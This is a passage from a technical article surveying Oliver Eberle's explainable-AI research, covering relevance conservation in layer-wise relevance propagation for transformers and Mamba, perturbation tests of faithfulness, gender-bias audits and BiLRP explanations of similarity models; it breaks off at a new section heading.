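# Oliver Eberle on what attribution methods reveal about model behavior

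## Relevance propagation and the case for conserving relevance

Oliver Eberle is a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Technische Universität Berlin and at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. Eberle works on explainable AI, the study of why a trained model produces the outputs it does, and is particularly interested in language models and in applications to history and cognitive science. According to BIFOLD's *Dr. Oliver Eberle*, Eberle received a master's degree in computational neuroscience in 2017 and a doctorate in machine learning in 2022. Eberle's views are spread across papers with Eberle as first author, papers that colleagues led, and talks, chiefly the October 2024 lecture *Interpretability for Deep Learning* at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. The argument for conserving relevance in transformers, on which several later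 papers build, appeared in a paper with six authors, of whom Eberle was the third.

### Attribution and the sharing rule

An attribution method takes one output of a model and scores each part of the input by its contribution to that output. For example, a classifier might read a film review and output a number that is high for a favorable review and low for a hostile one. An attribution might give "best" a large positive score, "dull" a negative one and "the" a score near zero. Printing the words with positive scores in red and those with negative scores in blue produces a heatmap. For an image, the method scores pixels instead of words.

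A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so each product is that input's contribution to the output. A neural network stacks many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so no single product connects a word to the output. To get around this, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and passes it backward through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Two of the inventors, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, later wrote several papers with Eberle.

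At each neuron the basic sharing rule is simple proportion. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ the weight that connects it to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ the relevance that k already holds. Neuron i then receives from k the share

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and 3 to a neuron whose output is 5. If this neuron is the output of the network, it starts with a relevance of 5, and the inputs get 2 and 3. If it is in the middle of the network and receives a relevance of 10 from the later layers, the inputs get 4 and 6. An input's share can also be negative. If the contributions are 8 and −3, the output is still 5, and a relevance of 5 splits into 8 and −3. When a neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

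LRP's conservation requirement is that the shares a neuron passes down add up to the relevance it held. The total is therefore the same at every layer, and the scores on the inputs add up to the output. Other attribution methods have an overall version of this requirement, under names such as "completeness" or "efficiency", but LRP applies it to every layer and even every neuron.

Conserving relevance is a weak requirement on its own, because a great many scoring schemes satisfy it, including some that make no sense. Bach and colleagues showed this with a counterexample that divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The total is still correct, but contributions of 8 and −3 get shares of about 3.64 and 1.36, so the second input has a positive score even though it lowered the output.

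### Gradient×Input and how to test it

LRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain types of layer that the 2015 rules did not anticipate. A cheap alternative was to hand in Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the output's local rate of change with respect to it:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the network's output. Deep-learning software computes these rates of change automatically, so nobody has to design a rule for each layer. In a linear layer without a constant term, the rate of change is the weight, and the scores equal LRP's proportional shares.

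Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, the six-author paper with Eberle, examined whether Gradient×Input survives the move to transformers. Their approach was to read it as if it were a version of LRP. If a layer has inputs x and outputs y, one can write down the Gradient×Input scores for both, join them with the chain rule of calculus, and arrive at

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

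This has the form of an LRP rule, which redistributes fractions of each output's relevance to the inputs. One can therefore check each layer separately by comparing the relevance going in with the relevance coming out. If every layer conserves relevance, the whole network does too, so when the network doesn't, these checks show which layers are responsible.

Gradient×Input conserves relevance across a layer if multiplying all the layer's inputs by a positive factor multiplies its outputs by the same factor. This follows from Euler's theorem on functions that scale this way. Linear layers without constant terms do, and so does the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. This helps explain why Gradient×Input could seem to work reasonably well on older networks. Ali and colleagues found that two parts of the transformer, attention heads and LayerNorm, break conservation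 badly, and neither scales this way.

### The extra term in attention

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. An attention head lets one position in the text draw on the others. Its output at position j is a weighted average of the token vectors:

yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ pᵢⱼ

For each position j, the weights pᵢⱼ add up to one. The head computes them from matching scores qᵢⱼ, which measure how well token xᵢ matches the "query" token x′ⱼ. A token therefore affects the output both through its content, which enters the average directly, and through its matching score, which changes the weights.

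Gradient×Input counts both routes, and the total comes out wrong. Ali and colleagues derive the following balance:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

The left side is the relevance that arrives at the inputs, and the first term on the right is the relevance that left the outputs. The last term is the error. Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, with the attention weights of position j as the probabilities. It appears twice because the averaged tokens and the query tokens each bring in one copy. Conservation requires the whole term to be zero, which is unlikely, since the head computes q from x in the first place and the two will tend to vary together. (The paper states the equation for tokens and scores with a mean of zero, but the two extra terms in its general version both equal this covariance without that assumption.)

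A small constructed example shows the size of the error. Let each token be a single number instead of a vector, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Let the query be 1.099 (the natural logarithm of 3), and let the matching score be token times query. The scores are then 1.099 and 0, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is 0.75. Gradient×Input assigns 0.956 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.206 to the query. These add up to 1.162, which exceeds the output by 0.412, twice the covariance of 0.206.

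The error can go in either direction, depending on the signs of the covariance and the gradient. Ali and colleagues warn that in a real model with many heads, the explanation may over-represent some heads and under-represent others. A reader could not detect this from the heatmap.

### The collapse in LayerNorm

LayerNorm is a step that keeps activations in a steady range. It subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

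yᵢ = (xᵢ − E[x]) / √(ε + Var[x])

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For this layer the balance is

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

The bracket equals ε divided by ε + Var[x], which is tiny when ε is small compared with the variance. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse" and regard it as the more severe of the two faults. It happens because, as the scaling test shows, doubling every input to LayerNorm also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

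An input of two numbers is enough to show this. If we ignore ε, the input (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its normalized values are (−1, 1). If the model's output is the second of these, it equals 1. Raising the 3 to 3.1 shifts both the mean and the standard deviation, but the normalized values are still (−1, 1). A small change to the first entry also leaves them unchanged. Both gradients are therefore zero, so Gradient×Input assigns 0 to each input and leaves the output of 1 unexplained.

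Next, we hold the standard deviation fixed at 1 and let only the mean vary with the input. The output becomes x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)/2, or x₂/2 − x₁/2. The first entry contributes −0.5 and the second 1.5, which add up to 1. The signs also make sense. The second normalized value is high because the second entry is large and the first is small.

A two-entry vector is an extreme case because every individual score is zero. In a longer vector the scores usually differ from zero, but the positive and negative ones cancel, so their total still bears no relation to the output. The zero gradient in the two-entry case correctly shows that the output does not respond to small changes in either entry. Ali and colleagues object that the gradient describes the function only locally, which differs from how much each input contributed to the prediction.

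### Two rules and one line of code

The remedy is to freeze the troublesome factor in each layer while computing the explanation. Ali and colleagues state it as two rules.

For attention heads, treat the weights pᵢⱼ as constants. The head is then an ordinary linear layer that happens to have these weights, and relevance goes back by simple proportion:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [ xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₕ xₕpₕⱼ ] · R(yⱼ)

For LayerNorm, treat the normalizing factor 1/√(ε + Var[x]) as a constant. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear too, and the proportional rule becomes

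R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [ xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₕ xₕ(δₕⱼ − 1/N) ] · R(yⱼ)

where N is the number of entries in the mean, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same entry and 0 otherwise. The normalizing factor itself has canceled out of the fraction. Put in the input (1, 3), with a relevance of 1 on the second output and 0 on the first, and the shares are again −0.5 and 1.5.

These formulas don't have to be programmed by hand. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, the command detach() keeps a number's value but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues apply it to the attention weights in every head and to the denominator in every LayerNorm, then run Gradient×Input on the altered code. Detaching affects only the backward pass, so the model's predictions don't change. The explanation is also slightly faster to compute, at 0.012 seconds per movie-review sentence compared with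 0.017 for ordinary Gradient×Input, because it requires fewer gradients.

Freezing the attention weights makes them constants, so the query token no longer has any connection to the head's output and its relevance as a query is zero by construction. In the constructed attention case, the first token now receives 0.75, which matches the output, and the query's 0.206 disappears. These scores therefore don't explain why the head attended to the first token rather than the second.

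Ali and colleagues had a precedent for accepting this. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) dealt with a similar problem in LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, in which a "gate" multiplies a signal to let more or less of it through. They justified a rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In a transformer, the attention weights act as the gate. The analogy is imperfect because working out what to attend to is a large part of what a transformer does. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that the rule gives the query and key computations no attribution and makes the explanation less faithful.

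### Why relevance should be conserved

The plainest reason to make the scores add up is that conservation keeps the backward pass from artificially amplifying or suppressing a feature's relevance (*MambaLRP*, by Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024, with Eberle as last author). If a layer doubles the relevance that passes through it, every input that reaches the output through that layer looks twice as important as it should relative to inputs that take another path. The doubling comes from the explanation method, not the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point and applies the same two rules to scores for a model's internal components.

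Conservation also puts the scores in the same unit as the output. As Achtibat and colleagues note, when the scores sum to the output, one can compare the size of each score with the size of the prediction. If one input scores 1.5 and the output is 1, the other inputs must together have subtracted 0.5. If the sum is arbitrary, one can interpret only the ranking of the inputs, and the errors in attention heads can disturb that ranking too.

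The most practical use of conservation may be finding faults. The MambaLRP paper applies the 2022 procedure to Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step and carries along a running state, whereas a transformer compares tokens with each other. The paper starts with Gradient×Input, writes out the relevance balance for each component, looks for terms that violate conservation, and removes them by detaching part of the computation. It identifies three components that violate conservation. One of them multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so doubling each quantity quadruples the product, and Gradient×Input returns twice the relevance that the component received.

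Conservation narrows the choice of rule for this multiplication but does not settle it, much as Bach and colleagues' counterexample would lead one to expect. One can get the correct total either by freezing one of the two factors, as in the attention rule, or by freezing half of the product, so that both factors keep a share. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues chose the second option because it stays closer to the direction of the original gradient and did better when they compared the two in an experiment.

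Conserved scores also cannot be used to predict what would happen if an input changed. In the earlier example with input (1, 3), the second entry had a score of 1.5, but replacing it with 0 in the real LayerNorm lowers the output from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. The first entry had a score of −0.5, but replacing it with 0 leaves the output at 1. The scores are exact for the version of the layer with the frozen standard deviation, but the algebra does not show whether that version is a good approximation of the model.

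It is also unclear whether the inputs should always account for the whole output. Achtibat and colleagues accept strict conservation for matrix multiplication and for some forms of normalization, where an input of zero gives an output of zero. They reject it for softmax, the function that turns matching scores into attention weights. When all N inputs are zero, softmax still produces equal weights of 1/N, so they think it more accurate to assign the part of the relevance that doesn't come from the inputs to a constant term. Ali and colleagues avoid this question by sending no relevance through the softmax, but a milder form of it arises in linear layers, which often contain constant terms. They suspect these terms cause the small gaps that remain between their scores and the model's output.

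A large violation of conservation, like the one in LayerNorm, therefore seems to be good evidence that something is wrong with an explanation, while a correct total is only weak evidence that the explanation is right. Eberle words his own claim fairly cautiously, writing in the abstract of the talk *Explainable structured machine learning in similarity, graph and transformer models* (2023) that careful treatment of a model's structure "can improve" the faithfulness of explanations, meaning how well they match what the model relies on. That claim has to be tested by experiment, and in the 2022 paper the two rules together beat plain Gradient×Input on all nine datasets when inputs were added back in order of relevance.

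## How explanations are tested and what they show about bias

A rule that divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs conserves relevance, but in a fully connected network it gives every input the same score no matter what the model has learned. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately, usually by changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and checking whether the output changes.

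### Removing and adding inputs

Such a perturbation test starts with an input, for example a sentence, and the scores that an attribution method has assigned to its words. The experimenter removes the words in order of score and plots the model's output after each removal. If the highest-scoring words go first and the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The test also works in reverse, adding words to an empty sentence. Suppose a classifier gives an empty review a 50% chance of being favorable. If adding "best" first raises this to 90%, the curve starts high and the area is large. If a method ranks "the" first, the curve stays flat until "best" is added, and the area is smaller.

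Ali and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on nine datasets, seven of them text. In the activation test, they replaced every token with a placeholder for an unknown word, restored the originals from most to least relevant, and tracked the probability of the correct class. In the pruning test, they started from the full sentence and blanked out the tokens whose scores were closest to zero. The output should barely change, so a smaller squared error is better.

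On SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, a random order gave an activation area of 0.664. Plain Gradient×Input reached 0.847, and the two rules for attention and LayerNorm together reached 0.908. The pruning error on the same data fell from 2.10 to 1.56. The two rules together scored best on every dataset in both tests, though sometimes narrowly. Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule, which alone scored 0.907 on SST-2. The attention rule alone scored 0.855 and slightly lowered the result on IMDB, a larger set of film reviews. This fits the earlier diagnosis that LayerNorm breaks conservation more than attention does.

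The results on handwritten digits are harder to reconcile with the case for conservation. Ali and colleagues found that the summed Gradient×Input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output there, which is a severe violation of conservation. Yet Gradient×Input had an activation area of 0.942, against 0.948 for the two rules. The activation test uses only the order of the scores, so an explanation can do well on it even when the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

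Removing words may also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried to limit this problem when they tested MambaLRP, their version of LRP for the Mamba architecture. They removed features in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. Both orders remove the same number of features, so the subtraction should cancel some of the damage that any removal does, and a random ranking scores about zero.

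For a small Mamba model on SST-2, MambaLRP scored 1.978 and Gradient×Input scored 0.078. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, MambaLRP scored 4.715, an attention-based method came second with 2.676, and Gradient×Input scored −0.018. Gradient×Input did worse than chance for a larger Mamba model on medical biographies. Its score of −1.434 means that removing the words it ranked lowest hurt the output more than removing those it ranked highest.

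Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared ways to handle the multiplication that doubles relevance in Mamba. On SST-2, freezing half of the product gave a score of 1.978, freezing one of the two factors gave 1.577, and leaving the doubling uncorrected gave 1.721. One of the two conserving rules therefore did worse than no correction, and the same was true on ImageNet. This is probably the clearest evidence in these papers that restoring conservation does not by itself make an explanation more faithful.

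### Rival versions of LRP

Because the 2022 rule freezes the attention weights, it can't explain why a model drew on one passage and not another. That may be what matters most to someone checking how a chatbot found its answer in a long document. Achtibat and colleagues therefore designed AttnLRP to also send relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. They report that it was more faithful than the alternatives they tried on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

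Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, restate the AttnLRP rules compactly. Where the model multiplies attention weights by token content, each side gets half of the relevance. A matching score xᵢ that enters the softmax then receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where sᵢ is the attention weight that comes out and Rᵢ is the relevance that this weight holds. In the earlier attention example, the frozen rule assigned the whole output of 0.75 to the first token. AttnLRP assigns it about 0.43, the query 0.05, and the constant term of the softmax 0.27. The query now gets some credit for directing attention to the first token, but more than a third of the output no longer belongs to any input.

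Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP, too, is incomplete because it leaves out the relevance of positional encodings. These are numbers that mark each token's place, and a transformer does not register word order without them. Many models add them to the token's vector at the input. Suppose a word contributes 3 to an entry of that vector, its position contributes 2, and a relevance of 5 arrives there. Reporting only the word's 3 breaks conservation because the position's 2 is lost.

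This objection carries only limited weight against Ali and colleagues' own conservation check, which used the combined vectors and so included the position's share without separating it. It matters more for rotary encodings, which LLaMA and many other recent models use. Rotary encodings act on the queries and keys inside each attention layer, where the frozen rule sends no relevance. Bakish and colleagues give the positional encoding in every layer its own score and add the positive parts to the token's total. Position scores alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP on LLaMa-2 7B, with an activation area of 0.771 compared with 0.779.

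*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) provides the most recent comparison. It treats the backward pass as a two-player game and derives new variants of LRP from it, with the attention weights frozen as in the 2022 rule. The table compares AttnLRP with each of these competing methods.

| Source | Model and test | AttnLRP | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | LLaMa-2 7B, film reviews: activation area (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.796 |
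| Bakish and colleagues | Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews: pruning error (lower is better) | 4.030 | 4.082 |
| Bakish and colleagues | DeiT-Base, images: most relevant parts removed first, labeled class (lower is better) | 8.032 | 9.237 |
| Lee and Millan Arias | ViT-B/16, images: area between removal curves (higher is better) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | ViT-B/16, images: pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 6.43 | 7.48 |
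| *Playing the Network Backward* | ViT-B/16, images: relevance inside the object's outline (higher is better) | 0.644 | 0.711 |

Positional scores helped in most of the language tests. Bakish and colleagues write that their method beat AttnLRP on every measure for the fine-tuned language models, but their figure for pruning Tiny-LLaMa is an exception. On images, AttnLRP did better in half of the tests that removed the most relevant parts first.

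Lee and Millan Arias's method tied in their experiment even though it skipped the softmax. Removing part of an image also changes the attention weights, and the test measures that effect, so one would expect a rule that treats those weights as fixed to lose. The tie was on one vision model with tuned settings. In *Playing the Network Backward*, by contrast, AttnLRP led on pixel flipping, and the game-based variant still trailed at 6.78 when its settings were chosen for faithfulness. These methods differ in more than their treatment of attention, so it remains unclear how much propagating relevance through the softmax adds.

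### Faithfulness and plausibility

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table measures plausibility, which is how well a heatmap agrees with what people would point to. A heatmap scores well if it stays within an outline that a person drew around the object. If a classifier recognizes ships by the sea around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the sea and will score poorly. Eberle has worked on several studies that compare explanations with human behavior.

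*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) correlated several models' scores for each word with the average time that readers' eyes rested on it. The eye-tracking recordings came from 12 native English speakers, who read 400 movie-review sentences for sentiment and 407 Wikipedia sentences for relations between the people and things named in them. Attention flow, which traces attention through all the layers of a transformer, matched gaze about as well as an established cognitive model of reading. LRP scores from two small networks matched gaze less well.

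Brandl and colleagues then fed words to a fine-tuned BERT model in the order of each ranking. The LRP rankings, which looked the least human, were the most effective at producing the correct answer, ahead of human gaze and every attention flow. LRP concentrated its scores on a few words, whereas people spread their gaze more widely, perhaps because ordinary reading habits persist even when readers have a specific task. The LRP rankings came from networks other than BERT, so the experiment shows which words help BERT, which is not quite the same as testing an explanation of BERT.

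People can also mark the words that justify an answer, which together are called a rationale. But an explanation may depend on which alternative someone has in mind. For example, "Why is this person a dentist?" and "Why a dentist rather than a surgeon?" could call for different words. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), people intuitively produce and interpret explanations by contrasting an answer with alternatives.

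In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that contrastive explanations are always closer to human ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, on four datasets and extracted explanations with LRP, Gradient×Input and a method based on the size of the gradient. They also collected human rationales for 100 short biographies, both with and without a named alternative. Contrastive and non-contrastive explanations largely agreed, for models and for people, and the models' explanations matched the human rationales equally well in both settings. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast. A hundred biographies from one dataset is a narrow base for a claim about people in general, but the result casts doubt on the assumption.

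Rationales take effort to collect because annotators have to mark the text after finishing the task. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024), co-authored by Eberle, explores an easier method. The researchers used an ordinary webcam to record where people looked while they read a text and solved a task. They then ranked explanation methods by comparing them with this gaze data, and the ranking was similar to the one based on rationales. How well the answer could be recovered from gaze varied by language, with promising results for German. Webcam data may therefore be a practical way to measure plausibility, but it can't replace a perturbation test. If a model relies on something that no sensible person would point to, a faithful explanation will be implausible, and auditors are often looking for this kind of reliance.

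### Looking for shortcuts and bias

Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes a well-known early case in which an image classifier learned to identify horse photos by a copyright watermark that many of them carried, not by the horse. The classifier performed well, which hid the problem until LRP heatmaps revealed it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a vision model built on Mamba, where MambaLRP highlighted a Chinese watermark as evidence for the predicted class. Other explanation methods missed the watermark or showed it only in part. LRP has also exposed shortcuts in models that judge how similar two texts are.

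Language models can take shortcuts even when they give the right answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in a long stretch of filler text and had a Mamba model complete the phrase "The passkey is". They then checked whether the two most relevant tokens, according to MambaLRP, came from the sentence with the passkey. In one example, the text contained both the passkey, 6300, and an instruction to pass the key to room 6300. The model produced the correct number, but MambaLRP attributed the second part, "300", to the room number. An accuracy test would have counted this answer as correct. Changing the room number and running the model again would be a simple way to confirm that the model relied on it.

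Rezaei Jafari and colleagues audited models for gender bias using biographies from five medical occupations. For each biography, they counted the gendered words among the five tokens with the highest MambaLRP scores. In the nurse class, 5.8% of these tokens were female words for the smaller Mamba model, and none were male words. Gendered words made up 4.2% of the tokens for a larger Mamba model, 6% for RoBERTa and 24% for GPT-2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba depends less on gendered words and that bias falls with model size. GPT-2's share is much higher, but RoBERTa's is only 0.2 percentage points above the smaller Mamba model's, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

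They judged the importance of the bias by this share alone, without removing the gendered words or swapping "she" for "he" to see how often the predicted occupation changed. The perturbation tests support MambaLRP's rankings in general, but they don't measure how much a particular group of words affects a particular class.

Ali and colleagues audited a public version of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs and ranked the names in the reviews by relevance. They found no consistent gap between male and female names, but the names that contributed most to a positive rating were common Western male ones such as "lee", "barry" and "coen", while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among the most negative. Some of these names presumably belong to well-known directors and actors, so the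 scores may partly reflect what critics thought of their films, but the audit doesn't show how the names came to affect the model's output.

A common alternative to attribution is to insert different names into a fixed sentence and compare the outputs. Ali and colleagues object that such sentences may differ from the training data and cause unstable predictions, whereas attribution works on real text. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to their own perturbation tests, which fill sentences with placeholders.

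A high score for a gendered word gives an auditor something specific to check, but a low score is much weaker evidence that a model is unbiased. Counting only the top five tokens misses a gendered word ranked sixth, as well as gender information spread thinly over many words, such as a first name, a college and a hobby. The propagation rules also freeze attention weights, so "she" gets no credit for changing which other words the model attends to. MambaLRP similarly freezes the quantities that control what Mamba keeps in memory, so a word gets no credit for changing what the model retains. Either effect could contribute to bias that the scores miss.

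LRP also requires access to a model's weights and internal activations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that approximate gradients might help with proprietary systems. In BIFOLD's 2025 *Expert Opinions on the Recent Success of DeepSeek*, Eberle said that ChatGPT offers outsiders only an interface, without open access to its trained parameters. Eberle's interpretability work uses open models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Mamba. An outside auditor can still swap names in a prompt to ChatGPT and compare the answers, but only its owner, or someone the owner gives access to, can run LRP on it.

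Studying an open model instead only partly solves the problem. Eberle noted that open model families have largely similar structures and differ mainly in their training methods and data. So a propagation rule developed for one should carry over to others fairly easily. But biases depend heavily on the training data, so a finding about gendered words in Llama may not hold for ChatGPT.

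## Why heatmaps miss interactions between inputs

A heatmap can show that a film-review classifier relied on "didn't" and on "like", but not whether the model combined the two words or counted them separately. In papers with several groups of co-authors, Eberle has argued that some predictions depend on combinations of features, and that explanations of those predictions should score the combinations themselves. The abstract of the 2024 IPAM lecture lists "higher-order interactions" among the things Eberle wants to reveal.

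### Two models with the same heatmap

A small constructed example proves that single-feature scores can't always do this. Suppose a model compares two texts of two words each, "cancer treatment" and "tumor therapy", and outputs a similarity of 2. Write the contribution of each word pair in a grid, with the words of the first text as rows and those of the second as columns. A sensible model matches the first word with the first and the second with the second. A faulty model matches them crosswise, "cancer" with "therapy" and "treatment" with "tumor":

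Sensible model: [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

Faulty model: [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

A heatmap scores each word of the first text by summing its row in the grid, and each word of the second text by summing its column. Every sum is 1 in both grids, so the two models have the same heatmap, with all four words equally relevant. A better rule for scoring single words would not help, because the correct word scores are the same for both models. The heatmap loses more information as the texts get longer, since two 20-word sentences have 400 word pairs but only 40 word scores.

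### How BiLRP scores pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a version of LRP called BiLRP for models like these. Such a model passes each input through a network that turns it into an embedding, a list of h numbers. The similarity score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products:

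y(x, x′) = Σₘ φₘ(x) · φₘ(x′)

Here φₘ(x) is the m-th number in the embedding of x. Each of these numbers is an output of the network, so ordinary LRP can trace it back to the input. BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings, which takes 2h backward passes. It then takes each pair of features, one from each input, multiplies their scores for the same m, and adds up the products:

Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ Rᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ · Rᵢ′⁽ᵐ⁾

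Suppose each embedding in the example has two numbers. In the sensible model, "cancer" and "tumor" each add 1 to the first number, while "treatment" and "therapy" each add 1 to the second. LRP on the first number gives the scores (1, 0) for both texts, so only the product for "cancer" and "tumor" is nonzero. For the second number, only the product for "treatment" and "therapy" is nonzero. In the faulty model, "therapy" adds to the first number and "tumor" to the second, so the nonzero products pair "cancer" with "therapy" and "treatment" with "tumor".

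Conservation carries over too. If the LRP scores for each φₘ add up to φₘ, the pair scores add up to the similarity. Replacing LRP with Gradient×Input gives a simpler method, Hessian×Product, which Eberle and colleagues used as a baseline.

### Digits, photographs and astronomical tables

To test BiLRP, Eberle and his colleagues needed a model for which they already knew which pairs of inputs mattered. They wrote a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, and trained a network until it reproduced the program's answers almost perfectly. BiLRP's pair scores agreed with the true matches better than any baseline's. Hessian×Product came second but added spurious negative scores. The test assumes that a program and a network with the same outputs should have the same explanation, which is debatable because BiLRP's explanations depend on the network's layers. BiLRP also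 did best with a particular small, nonzero value of one LRP parameter, and that value can't be tuned the same way on an ordinary model, where the true matches are unknown.

Eberle and colleagues then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They measured how similar its internal features were for neighboring frames of sports videos. In a soccer example, BiLRP attributed a sizable part of the similarity to the corner flag, which had not moved. A high similarity is therefore not enough to show that the network recognizes the player despite the player's movement.

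On photographs of faces, BiLRP's scores for the network's last feature layer concentrated on the eyes or nose, while those for an intermediate layer covered more of the face. Eberle and colleagues guessed that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer. On one face dataset, accuracy was 62% for the intermediate layer and 19% for the last. This result is good evidence for the guess because the test could have refuted it, though an ordinary heatmap might have suggested the same guess.

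Pairs matter more in their historical application. The Sphaera Corpus contains 358 scanned astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century, many with tables of numbers. Historians want to know which books share tables, but comparing long tables by hand takes experts a long time. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to detect single digits from a few hundred labeled examples. They then added fixed layers that count how often each two-digit combination, from 00 to 99, occurs on a page. The similarity of two tables is the dot product of their 100 counts.

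They tested this network on two tables with the same content. BiLRP showed that the network matched the right digits with each other, even at different places on the page. VGG-16 did not distinguish between digit pairs and relied partly on the table borders. Eberle and colleagues stress that a single pair of tables was enough to see this. One pair can expose a flaw in VGG-16, but it is weak evidence that the other network works across the whole corpus. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) later extended the automated study of tables to the entire corpus and used it to trace how astronomy teaching at European universities became more mathematical between 1472 and 1650.

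### What makes two texts similar to a language model

Search engines and chatbots that look up documents often rank texts by the dot product of their embeddings. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied BiLRP to models that compare texts this way, using the rules that treat attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants.

They first fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, so they again knew the correct pairs. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with these pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. Directly comparing BERT's token vectors gave 0.67, and Hessian×Product gave 0.62. Hessian×Product's low score is unsurprising, since it has the same conservation failures as Gradient×Input.

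BiLRP also did best in a perturbation test on ordinary sentences. But to rank the tokens, Vasileiou and Eberle had to sum the pair scores into one score per token. The test would have given the same result for the sensible grid and the faulty one, so it supports BiLRP's token scores but not its pair scores.

The main study compared four models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Two were BERT and its multilingual version, mBERT. The other two, SBERT and SGPT, were fine-tuned to judge similarity. SBERT builds on BERT-type models, and SGPT builds on an open model similar to GPT-3. On STSb, a set drawn from captions, headlines and forums, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for SBERT and 0.47 for BERT with averaged token vectors.

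Vasileiou and Eberle added up the BiLRP scores by part of speech over the 1,379 test pairs of STSb. For SBERT, the largest contributions came from pairing nouns with nouns, verbs, and the separator, a marker that BERT-type models add to the end of a text. For BERT, the largest came from pairing one text's separator with the other's, although every text has one. These scores are totals, so common types of word tend to score higher.

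On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, BERT and SBERT relied mostly on identical or closely related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers". SGPT's top word pairs more often included the names of gene-regulating molecules, which Vasileiou and Eberle take as a sign of better biomedical matching. But its top pairs also included "regulated" with "of". SGPT's correlation with the human ratings was only slightly higher than SBERT's (0.70 versus 0.67).

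All three models did well on highly similar sentences and worse on dissimilar ones. Vasileiou and Eberle describe similarity in these models as a "bag of interactions", and suggest that matching words is often enough when two texts agree but not when they differ by a negation. For example, "the drug shrank the tumor" and "the drug did not shrink the tumor" share nearly all their words. This explanation is plausible, but Vasileiou and Eberle did not test it by adding or removing negations.

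BiLRP would also have trouble showing how a negation works. Each of its pairs contains one word from each text, but "not" and "shrink" are in the same text. Comparing them with "shrank" involves three words.

### Walks through a graph

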